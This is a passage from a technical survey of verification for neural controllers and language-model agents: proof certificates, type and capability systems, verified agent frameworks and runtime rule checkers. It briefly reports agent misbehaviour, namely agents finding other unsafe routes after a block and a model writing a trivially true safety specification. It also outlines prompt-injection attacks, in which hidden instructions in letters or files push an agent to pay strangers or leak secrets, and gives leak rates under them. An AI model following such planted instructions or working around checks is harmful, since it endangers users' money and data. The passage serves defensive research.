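The box has more than doubled in width in both dimensions, partly because it contains states that cannot occur. For example, the cart cannot be 11.53 m from the wall and moving at 9.1 m/s, since only a cart that started slowly and braked hard would be that far away. These extra states produce more extra states in the next cycle. After enough cycles, the box may include states where the cart hits the wall even though no real run reaches it, and the analysis ends without an answer. To delay this, tools split the box or use shapes that represent how distance, speed and command depend on one another.

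The result covers only a fixed number of cycles, unless one box lies inside an earlier one, as with Chaudhury and colleagues' wheeled robot.

Predicate abstraction can also produce a guarantee without a time limit. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, such as "the speed is at most 10 m/s" and "the cart is recoverable". Each combination of answers defines a cell. For every pair of cells A and B, the verifier checks whether the network's command can take the system from some state in A to some state in B, and it draws an arrow from A to B unless the answer is UNSAT. The resulting finite graph contains every possible run. If no path leads from a starting cell to an unsafe one, the system is safe indefinitely.

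A path to an unsafe cell may be a false alarm. The system may be able to enter a cell at one point and move to the unsafe cell from another, even though no real run connects the two points. Engineers then add a predicate that separates the two points and repeat the analysis. This can take a lot of computation, since k predicates create up to 2ᵏ cells and every pair needs a query.

### A proof tree for the verifier's answer

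A mature verifier is a large program, and in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) consider it close to infeasible to prove one correct directly. Besides having ordinary bugs, verifiers make rounding errors because they manipulate thousands of equations in floating-point arithmetic for speed. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Accumulated errors can make a verifier report UNSAT when a counterexample exists.

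A false SAT is easy to detect, because the supposed counterexample fails when someone runs the network on it. An UNSAT answer normally comes with no evidence. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by modifying the Marabou verifier to produce a certificate with each UNSAT answer. A small checker can then confirm the answer without repeating the search, as with proof-carrying code.

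The certificate is a tree that records the verifier's case splits. Each leaf contains multipliers that combine the constraints of that case into an obvious contradiction. For example, a network might have a single neuron, y = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and the question might be whether y can be at least 1.5. Bound propagation would settle this immediately, but the example is small enough to show a complete proof.

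In the active case, x ≥ 0 and y = x. The proof uses three of the constraints, each with a multiplier of 1:

- y − x ≤ 0
- x ≤ 1
- −y ≤ −1.5

When the checker adds them, the variables cancel and leave 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false.

In the inactive case, x ≤ 0 and y = 0. Two constraints are enough, again with multipliers of 1:

- y ≤ 0
- −y ≤ −1.5

Their sum is 0 ≤ −1.5, which is also false. Every x belongs to at least one of the two cases, so no input gives an output of 1.5 or more.

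A list of multipliers like this is called a Farkas vector. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, gives the general argument in a few lines. Write the constraints of a case as Av ≤ b, where v contains all the variables. A Farkas vector λ has no negative entries and satisfies λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. If some v met all the constraints, then

0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0,

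which is impossible. By Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, such a vector exists for every linear system without a solution. A leaf that linear reasoning can close therefore always has a short proof.

Marabou's certificates store multipliers only for equations, and the checker looks up the bounds itself. For the active case, the leaf stores one multiplier, 1, for the equation x − y = 0. Within the bounds, x − y is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the equation cannot hold. For the inactive case, the leaf only names y, because y's upper bound of 0 is below its lower bound of 1.5.

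Multipliers can also connect several layers. In an example from Isac and colleagues, a network computes b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁ and y = ReLU(b₂), with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. When both neurons are active, the equations include

- x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
- −2f₁ − b₂ = 0
- b₁ − f₁ = 0

Multiplying these equations by −2, 1 and −2 and adding them cancels the intermediate values b₁ and f₁, leaving −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. But x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1, and b₂ is at least 0 in the active phase, so the left side is at most −2.

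### Checking the tree

The checker goes through the tree from the root:

1. It confirms that the root contains the network and property of the original query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU neuron in the network, and updates the constraints.
3. It confirms that each additional bound follows from one of a fixed list of rules. For example, if y = ReLU(x) and y is at most 5, then x is at most 5.
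4. At each leaf, it computes the combination and confirms the contradiction.

The checker needs no search strategy and no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable than the verifier's. It runs quickly relative to the length of the proof, but a proof can be very large because the number of leaves in the proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. No known method always produces short proofs.

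Isac and colleagues tested the method on all 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries, and its proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Producing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than solving the query.

The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 queries. A more precise SMT solver showed, within 20 seconds per leaf, that they were all UNSAT, so the verifier had reached the correct answers through faulty proofs, probably because of rounding. These rejections would be called false blocks in a runtime checker. They also gave the engineers a short list of places where the verifier's arithmetic was unreliable.

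Two weaknesses remained in the trusted base. First, Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so the certificate does not cover the simplification. Second, the checker was an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point numbers.

Desmartin and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new version calculates with exact numbers. Imandra also verified separate proofs that an accepted leaf has no solution, that the two phases of a ReLU neuron cover all possibilities, and that each of the eight rules for additional bounds is correct. The researchers have not yet combined these proofs into a single theorem that the checker accepts only UNSAT queries.

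The Imandra checker gives more assurance but is much slower. On 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, it took about 106 seconds on average, compared with about 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. Checking a proof is usually faster than finding one, but the Imandra checker took more than a hundred times as long as Marabou took to find the proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the checkers to data structures they chose to make the Imandra version easier to verify, and they expect faster ones to help.

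The proof may also not hold for the deployed network, because it assumes exact real-number arithmetic and the deployed network rounds at every step. Cordeiro and colleagues report differences between the exact and rounded versions. If engineers can bound the deployed network's rounding error, they can prove the property with a margin larger than that bound.

### Smaller proofs

Marabou records every additional bound it derives, together with a proof, in case a later step uses it. Many turn out to be unnecessary. The method of Isac and colleagues starts at a finished leaf, traces the bounds used in its contradiction, then the bounds those depend on, and deletes the rest.

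The tool also removes bounds that are used in a proof but aren't necessary for it. In one of the paper's examples, the combination at a leaf is at most −2, and a derived bound contributes −1 of that. Without this bound, the maximum would be −1, which is still negative, so the contradiction still holds. The tool removes the bounds with the smallest contributions first, as long as the total stays below zero.

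These are average results for three of their six benchmarks, before and after minimisation. Proof size is the number of vectors, each of which can have an entry for every equation in the query:

| Networks | ReLU neurons | Proof size | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 s → 7.8 s | 266 s → 295 s |
| Certificates for control systems | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 s → 2.6 s | 87 s → 93 s |
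| Digit classifier | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s | 1,278 s → 1,583 s |

The digit classifier had the fewest vectors but by far the longest checking time, presumably because its vectors span many more equations. Before minimisation, checking its proofs took longer than the verification.

Minimisation also affects which queries can be solved. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original version ran out on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. When the tool deleted unused bounds during the search, it never ran out of memory, and the number of UNSAT answers rose from 82 to 107. It found counterexamples for 44 queries, which means the network breaks the rule in those cases, and exceeded the five-hour limit on the remaining 29.

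### Verifying a readable substitute

If a network breaks the rule or is too large to verify, engineers can train a simpler program to imitate it and verify the program instead. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced one such method, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in an action.

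VIPER runs the current tree in the environment, records which action the network would have chosen in each state, and trains a new tree on the accumulated data. It runs the tree because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would never have visited. VIPER also gives more weight to states where, by the network's estimates, a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward. The tree can then use its few branches for critical decisions rather than for states in which any action will do.

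Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for three tasks. They proved that the tree for a version of the video game Pong is robust, that the tree for a simpler game based on Pong never loses, and that the tree for balancing a pole on a cart is stable. All three trees performed as well as the original networks. However, these tasks have few input variables, and the Pong tree received the positions of the objects instead of the screen image.

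A tree with a single test could control the cart, holding its speed when the wall is at least 15 m away and braking at 5 m/s² otherwise. If the cart starts in a recoverable state at no more than 10 m/s, two short checks prove that it never hits the wall. The first is that holding the speed for one cycle from at least 15 m away leaves at least 10 m, which is enough to stop. The second is that full braking keeps every recoverable state recoverable. Neither action raises the speed, so it stays at or below 10 m/s.

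The same tree shows how simplicity can reduce performance. A cart approaching the wall at 2 m/s needs only 0.4 m to stop, but the tree brakes as soon as the cart is less than 15 m away. The cart stops more than 13 m from the wall and stays there. A network could have brought it much closer.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues avoid much of this loss in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) by keeping the network in control. Their method searches for a short program that imitates the network, together with an invariant that proves the program safe. If the invariant leaves out some starting states, the method looks for another program for those states and joins the programs with an if-then test. When the system runs, the network's action passes if the next state satisfies the invariant. Otherwise the program acts instead. This is a Simplex design in which an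 algorithm writes the backup and the switching rule.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a range of simulated control systems and report that the guard added little to the running time. Because the guard treats the network as a black box, the time it adds does not depend on how hard the network would be to verify.

A crude program still causes false blocks. For the cart, the invariant has to include a speed limit of 10 m/s, since the tree might not brake in time at higher speeds. If the network proposed an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² at 16 m and 10 m/s, the decision module with the full-braking backup would accept it, because its limit is 0.87 m/s². But the guard would reject it, because the speed would rise to 10.25 m/s.

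Whether the guarantee covers the network depends on what the engineers deploy:

| Deployed | Verified | The guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| The network | The network | The network, for the stated property and region |
| The extracted program | The program | The program, which has replaced the network |
| The network | The extracted program | Only the program, which is not in use |
| The network with the program as its guard | The program, its invariant and the switching test | The guarded system, whatever the network proposes |

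The third row is an easy mistake to make, because the program may agree with the network in every test. VIPER trains the tree on sampled states, so close agreement on those states is no better evidence about the remaining states than the cart's 10,000 successful test runs. The guard in the last row keeps the system safe under the model however badly the program imitates the network, but a bad imitation may make the guard override the network more often.

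## Type systems and verified interfaces for agents

Language models are far too large for these verifiers, and nobody knows how to extract a short program that could replace one. But an agent built on a language model can affect the world only by passing text to ordinary software. Usually this text is a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments. Some agents instead write a short program that calls several functions, with loops and conditions. A type checker can examine either form before it runs and reject it, regardless of why the model produced it.

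Many agents rely on constraints weaker than types or verified interfaces. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where a program calls a language model and uses the reply. It ranks constraints on the reply by strength. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model. A code-checked constraint is one that the program tests. A capability-bound constraint is one that the model has no means of breaking, as when an agent has no payment tool. Of the constraints found in prompts, 67% were only requests.

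### One payment under three kinds of type

Suppose a tenant asks an agent to read a letter from the landlord and pay the new rent, which the letter gives as €920. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, tested agents with a set of banking functions that includes this one:

`sendMoney(recipient: String, amount: Double, subject: String, date: String)`

These are plain types, which require the recipient to be text and the amount to be a number. The checker therefore rejects "nine hundred" as an amount but accepts −920 or 92,000, and it accepts any text as the recipient. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, checks tool calls only at this level.

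Plain types are more useful when the checker examines a whole program at once. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model fills a gap in a running program with new code, and the compiler checks all of that code before any of it runs. In one example, the code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100, then returns a sentence where the caller needs an integer. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. A language that checks types only during execution would subtract the 50 before detecting the error. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the model's programs, and the model used the error messages to try again.

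A refinement type adds a logical condition to a plain type:

`amount: {x: Double | 0 < x ≤ 1000}`

The number 920 passes immediately. If the program takes the amount from the letter, the checker cannot know its value and rejects the call, unless the program tests the amount first:

`if 0 < x and x ≤ 1000 then sendMoney(landlord, x, …) else report(x)`

The condition now holds whenever the payment runs, so the program passes, and the proof covers every possible letter.

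Models may struggle to write code that such a checker accepts. *TypePilot* (2025) found that language models could not use Stainless, a verifier for the programming language Scala, on their own, so it relied on Scala's ordinary types instead. For the rent, a programmer could define a type `Rent` whose only constructor tests the range, and the payment function would accept only a `Rent`. The model would not have to prove anything, because the range would be tested when the program runs.

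A limit on the amount does not stop the program from paying a stranger or emailing the letter to one, but capabilities can. A capability is a value that permits a particular effect and that code cannot create for itself. Suppose the tenant's software withholds `sendMoney` and supplies only a value called `landlord`, whose single function is `pay(amount)`. The program then cannot name another recipient. A hidden instruction in the letter might lead the model to write a program that pays someone else, but that program would not compile.

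| The model's program | Plain types | With a refined amount | With a refined amount and only the `landlord` capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the landlord "nine hundred" | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Pays the landlord €92,000 | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Pays a stranger €920 | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Pays the landlord €290 | accepted | accepted | accepted |

The last program has two digits the wrong way round, and all three checkers accept it.

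### How a leak becomes a type error

Withholding a function works only if the agent never needs it. An agent may need to read a private file and also send text to a cloud service. A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach, so a sandbox that permits both steps would also let the program send the file's contents to the service.

Odersky and colleagues built a system called TACIT to prevent this. The agent writes its actions in Scala 3, and the compiler uses an experimental feature called capture checking to record which capabilities each value can use. For example, a function that writes text to a file `f` has the type

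`String ->{f} Unit`

where `Unit` means that it returns no useful result. The braces contain the function's capture set. A function with an empty capture set is pure and has the type `String -> Unit`. It can compute a result but cannot write to a file, print or contact a server.

Private data arrives in a container called `Classified`, which the agent's program cannot open. The program can only ask the container to apply a function to its contents, using

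`map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]`

The plain arrow means that the function passed to `map` must be pure, and the result stays in a new container. In one of the benchmark runs, the agent's program read a GitHub key and tried to print it inside `map`. Printing requires a capability, so the function had type `String ->{x$1} Unit` instead of the required `String -> Unit`, and the compiler rejected the program before it ran. A function that converted the key to capital letters would have compiled, and its result would have stayed in the container.

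Capture sets also stop a program from keeping a capability after the code that grants it ends. TACIT grants access to a folder only within a marked block of code. If the program tries to return a function that would read a file after the block ends, the function's type would have to include a capability that doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the code.

This works only if the program can't hide a capability from the compiler, so the agent's code must use a restricted form of Scala without unchecked type conversions or reflection, which lets a program inspect and call code by name as it runs. Exceptions could also carry private data out of the container, but forbidding them is impractical, so TACIT catches them and turns them into ordinary failure values, which can stay inside.

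The agent can still do useful work with data that its model never receives. Its program can pass a sealed document to a second, trusted language model and get back a sealed summary. When the program prints the summary, the user receives the text, while the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`.

The trusted base includes the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, TACIT's library and any trusted model. The reusable part of the library is only about 1,000 lines long, but the compiler is much larger than the five-page checker for proof-carrying code. Machine-checked proofs cover the underlying type system, but there is still no proof that the restricted language gives the promised protection.

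### Blocked leaks and task performance

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of API keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 sets of malicious instructions hidden in files, which made 120 trials. In 11 further trials, the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. They ran every trial with the secrets as plain text and again with the secrets in `Classified` containers, and counted the trials in which a secret appeared in the agent's output:

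| Model | Trials | Leaks with plain text | Leaks with `Classified` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with hidden instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 requests for secrets | 2 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with hidden instructions | 3 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 requests for secrets | 8 | 0 |

Most of the hidden instructions failed even without the containers, so the 11 requests are the more informative test. The containers did not reduce performance on the ordinary tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with `Classified` and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's low score without the containers may be an artefact, since Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

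Another test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, with 963 attack trials for each of two models. No attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one counted as a success against o4-mini-high. In that trial the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended the attacker's hotel, which counted because the benchmark's scoring checked only for matching text.

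TACIT completed more tasks than CaMeL in some tests and fewer in others, although Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' usefulness as comparable. CaMeL tracks where data came from while the agent runs. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4%. With Gemini on the travel tasks, TACIT completed 64.3% and CaMeL completed 1.4%.

In the banking part of AgentDojo, `sendMoney` has the plain signature shown earlier and lists no required capability, so the compiler would accept a transfer to a stranger. Protection seems to come mainly from keeping untrusted text away from the agent's model.

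Agents did ordinary work about as well with typed programs as without them. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed programs than with standard tool calls. On 300 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax fixed 125 with TACIT and 130 without it. In the customer-service tests, between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs needed another attempt, depending on the model and domain. Type-checking a typical program took less than a second.

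### Skills with declared capabilities

Agents also load skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts, often from other developers. Metere proposes that each skill list the capabilities it needs and that the agent's software make three checks before loading it:

- A static analyser works out every effect the scripts could have and compares these effects with the list.
- A type checker confirms that the function that carries out tool calls accepts only listed capabilities.
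- A solver searches for a session of limited length in which something changes without a matching approval in the audit log.

The skill comes with the results of these checks, but the agent's software repeats the checks instead of trusting the results. In Metere's example, a skill that summarises web pages lists network access and file reading as its capabilities. The analyser finds that the skill's script also writes to a cache folder, so the skill's author has to add this capability to the list or change the script.

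The published software is weaker than the proposal. Its analyser searches for text patterns, so it can miss a forbidden call that a script makes under another name. Its dispatcher blocks unlisted calls at run time instead of relying on a type checker. The software also tries every sequence of capabilities instead of using a solver. With three listed capabilities and one symbol for anything else, a session of 100 calls has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰, so the program could never finish the 100-call check in Metere's example.

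Metere also claims that the dispatcher limits leaks to log₂(n + 1) bits per call, where n is the number of listed capabilities, or 2 bits for three capabilities. This limit counts only which capability the call uses, not the call's contents, so a permitted web request could still contain a whole document in its address.

### Containment verification

TACIT checks each new program that the model writes. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, instead verify the agent framework, the software that receives the model's actions and carries them out. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the model as a function with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. Since Dafny has no information about which value the function returns, the proof must hold for every possible `Action`.

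Suppose the tenant sets a total budget of €1,000. For each positive payment x, the framework makes the transfer only if

(total so far) + x ≤ 1,000.

If the total was within the budget before the action, it is still within the budget afterwards, whatever x is. If the programmer had checked only that x ≤ 1,000, two payments of €920 could bring the total to €1,840, so Dafny would reject the proof. The refinement type on a single amount would accept both payments.

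The general theorem compares an abstract model M, which is simple enough to prove safe, with a more detailed description I of the framework. Both receive the same type of action and have at least one possible next step for every state and action. In a step, action a takes the system from state s to state s′ and produces an event e, such as a transfer. A rejected action produces an event with no effect. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are allowed. The theorem has two assumptions:

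- Every step of M satisfies its policy Π_M, for every possible sequence of actions.
- I refines M. This means that there is a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events that meet the three conditions below.

The refinement conditions are:

1. The initial states of M and I are related by R.
2. Whenever their states are related and I takes a step, M can take a step with the same action that produces a related event and leads to a related state.
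3. For each such pair of steps, if M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I.

Every step of I then satisfies Π_I, whatever actions the model chooses. To prove this, we take any run of I and use the first two conditions to build a matching run of M one step at a time. Every step of the matching run satisfies Π_M by assumption, so by the third condition every step of the original run satisfies Π_I.

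In the payment example, M might store only the total, while I stores a list of transfers. R then holds when the total equals the sum of the list. Condition 2 requires M's total to rise by the amount of each transfer that I adds.

The theorem covers only events inside the framework. To apply it to real money, Moon and Varshney must also assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every external effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface. If the agent could also use a browser logged in to the bank, the theorem would still be true, but the agent could spend more than €1,000.

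### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. They proved three rules:

- The agent reads only files whose paths begin with the name of its workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

Dafny checked the proof for each route through the workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, then translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

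The proved rules allow more than they may seem to. For example, a rule that paths must begin with `/work` permits `/work/../secrets/key.txt`, which leads to a different folder. Unless other code resolves such paths first, the agent could read the key without breaking the rule. Similarly, if the approved tools include a command shell, the agent can do whatever the shell can. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend narrow interfaces.

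Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. A model that can read the framework's code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does. To prevent this, the model that wrote the safety property normally had no access to the code. The pipeline also checked that the Dafny files were well formed and that a proof failed when its main content was removed or when it contained a deliberate error.

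These checks missed a serious gap in a comparison test where Moon and Varshney let the model read the code. The agent was supposed to read only approved documents. The template for the safety property had a list for tool calls but none for documents, and the model left the tool-call list empty. The rule "every tool call on the list is approved" was therefore trivially true and did not restrict the documents. Dafny accepted the proof, and all three checks passed. When the model could not read the code, it recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule did restrict them.

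The trusted base contains the policy, the relations R and Q, Dafny's verifier and compiler, the code that converts the model's output into an `Action`, and the assumption of effect exclusivity. The proof does not cover timing, simultaneous operations or hardware faults. Moon and Varshney tested only two workflows, so it is unclear how much work a framework with dozens of action types would need.

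### What a passed type check establishes

If the type checker is sound, a program that passes the check uses only names available to it and calls every function with arguments of the right type. With refinement types, every stated condition also holds whenever the code that depends on it runs. With capture checking, no function uses a capability missing from its type. These guarantees depend on the supplied functions behaving as their types specify. *λ_A* (2026), a typed language for combining agents, has a machine-checked proof of type safety, but the proof assumes that every call to a model or tool returns a value, and real calls can time out.

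The program that pays €290 instead of €920 has all these properties. So does a program that pays nothing and reports success, or one that pays the rent twice, if the limit applies to each payment separately. Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude such errors from their guarantee, along with leaks through timing and anything done by external commands the agent is allowed to start.

To reject the €290 payment, a checker would need a rule that the amount must equal the rent in the letter. The rule is easy to state if the rent comes in a separate numerical field from a trusted source. If the rent appears only in the text of the letter, a person or program must first interpret the text, and the guarantee then depends on that interpretation.

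Richer types can describe more of a task. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses Lean to check whether the steps of an agent's workflow fit together under stated assumptions. Workflows that passed performed 11.94% better on average than those that failed, which suggests that the check finds real faults. This difference does not show that a passing workflow will do its task correctly.

The checks in many agents cover much less than they should. Weng and colleagues had language-model agents work out, without seeing the code, what each of their 496 call sites should check, and had people review the results. Although 82% of the sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met all the expected constraints. One coding agent, Codewhale, ran Python from the model's reply after checking only that the reply contained code. It did not require approval or use a sandbox, although its documentation described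 the feature as sandboxed. Weng and colleagues tested 60 possible ways to exploit such gaps, and 38 worked. Small changes that enforced the missing constraints in code stopped all 38.

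## Rules checked at each tool call

Types describe the arguments and effects of a call, but many business rules also depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. For example, an airline may require its agent to confirm that a passenger has not flown any part of a reservation before cancelling it. A runtime checker for such rules sits between the agent and its tools. It records earlier calls and decides whether to allow each new call before the call takes effect.

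The tools often accept calls that the policy forbids. In the airline part of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the cancellation function confirms that a reservation exists and cancels it, whether or not the passenger qualifies. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on these tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More*. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up in the wrong state although no tool had reported an error.

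### One cancellation, from proposal to retry

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, follow one such call through their checker. A user asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123. The agent looks up the reservation and then proposes

`Cancel-Resv("RES123", "other")`

The checker takes the function's name and its two arguments from the proposal. From the history it takes the list of completed calls, which so far contains only the lookup. It adds the proposed call to the end of this list, without a result, and tests the rule

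∀c: Cancel-Resv, ∃c′: No-Flown with c′ ≺ c, c′.rid = c.rid and c′.result = true.

Here c′ ≺ c means c′ came before c, and rid is the reservation number. The rule requires every cancellation to have an earlier `No-Flown` call that returned "true" for the same reservation. The list contains a cancellation but no such call, so the checker blocks the proposal.

The agent receives a message instead of a result. The message names the broken rule and ends with "Call No-Flown first." The agent makes that call, which returns "true", and proposes the cancellation again. This time the rule holds and the cancellation goes through. The checker doesn't need a solver for this because it only has to search a short list.

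### Rules about one call, the history or the origin of data

The simplest rules test only the proposed call, for example:

`block send_money(recipient, amount) if amount > 1000`

AgentSpec and Progent are languages for writing rules about tool calls. An AgentSpec rule names the calls that trigger it and the condition to test. Progent's rules are conditions on the function's name and arguments. A checker for a rule like the one above keeps no state, so it misses repeated payments, just as a refinement type on the amount does. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) points out that some rule engines keep state, but that developers then have to write custom code for each application.

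Temporal rules refer to the history directly, as the cancellation rule does. Kekatos and colleagues use metric first-order temporal logic, which adds variables and time limits to the temporal operators used for shields. A rule that every deletion needs an earlier approval has the form

□ ∀x (delete(x) → ◆ approved(x)),

where □ means "at every point in the trace" and ◆ means "now or at some earlier point". To check it, a monitor has to remember every x that someone has approved. If approvals expire after 24 hours, it must also store the time of each one, and it can forget those that have expired.

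In the general version of the rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested, x stands for the whole recorded conversation, so an approval to delete one file would cover every later deletion. If x instead stands for a particular file, the approval covers only that file, but the monitor must extract the file's name from both calls.

Some rules depend on where data came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a checker called FORGE for such rules. They write them in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. In one example, an agent has to summarise a document from an outside supplier. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker. These are three of the rules:

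- `Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).`
- `Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).`
- `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Two more rules define `HasSecret` in the same way, starting from sensitive input. The last rule blocks any message to an outside address if the message is tainted and carries a secret.

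Suppose event 3 is the supplier's document, event 5 is the content of a confidential file, and event 6 is the proposed email. The recorded facts are that event 3 is untrusted, event 5 is sensitive, and event 6 depends on both and goes to an outside address. The first rule marks event 3 as tainted, and the second marks event 6 as tainted because it depends on event 3. Event 6 also carries a secret because it depends on event 5, so the checker derives `Deny(6)` and blocks the email.

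For these rules, FORGE stores a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. Before each decision, it waits until its copy of the graph contains everything that could have influenced the proposed call. The decision then took a median of 0.19 milliseconds in a test with 32 agents running at once.

The graph is coarse because nobody can tell which parts of its context a language model used. FORGE therefore treats each reply as depending on every message the model received. Once the agent has read both files, the example rule blocks every email to an outside address, even one that only confirms a lunch appointment. Unnecessary edges cause false blocks like this one, but a missing edge is worse because it can let a forbidden call pass.

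### Simple checks that raised task success

Blocking an unsafe call prevents one violation but doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

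Reddy and colleagues had a better result with four short Python checks on the airline tasks. The checks read the database before a call changes it and do not use a language model. They reject

- cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown segments rule out;
- baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy;
- changes to the number of passengers;
- changes to a record that the agent has not yet read.

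GPT-4o-mini attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. The checks raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. Of the 31 additional successes, 25 came from the 26 tasks in which a check rejected something. In a repeat with 15 new runs per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the cancellation check succeeded in all 16 attempts across several models and settings, while agents without it succeeded at most once in 16 attempts. The check reads eligibility from the database, so the user's false claims do not affect it. A refusal may be enough in this task, because the correct outcome is to leave the reservation unchanged. In another task, the agent was repeatedly refused, did not find a permitted alternative,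 and failed all five times.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution did not make that call either. The comparison included a fifth check, on the cheapest fare class, that they left out of the main test:

| Check | Rejections | Correct | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
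| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Cheapest fare class | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The cancellation check produced almost all of the improvement. When each of the five checks was removed in turn, success fell only without this one. The baggage check was wrong 95% of the time, although it is as small, fixed and readable as the others.

These checks are not sound, because a call goes through if the check itself crashes. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid more false blocks. They also tested the checks on the same policy and tasks they wrote them for, so the results may be worse on new tasks. Similar checks did not help in the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. Success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the more capable GPT-5.2, the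 airline checks raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE with three models on the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The airline gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked something. Success in those combinations rose by 31.1 percentage points, enough to account for the whole average gain of 6.8 points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's airline score fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%, and the share of airline tasks it completed in all four runs fell from 76% to 68%.

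They also tested a system in which several agents look up drug labels to answer questions about side effects. The agents needed a supervisor's approval in each session. They made 40 unapproved requests in 15 runs without the checker and none in 15 runs with it, and they answered correctly in every run. The checker raised the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds because blocked agents had to request approval and try again.

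### How much ordinary work origin rules block

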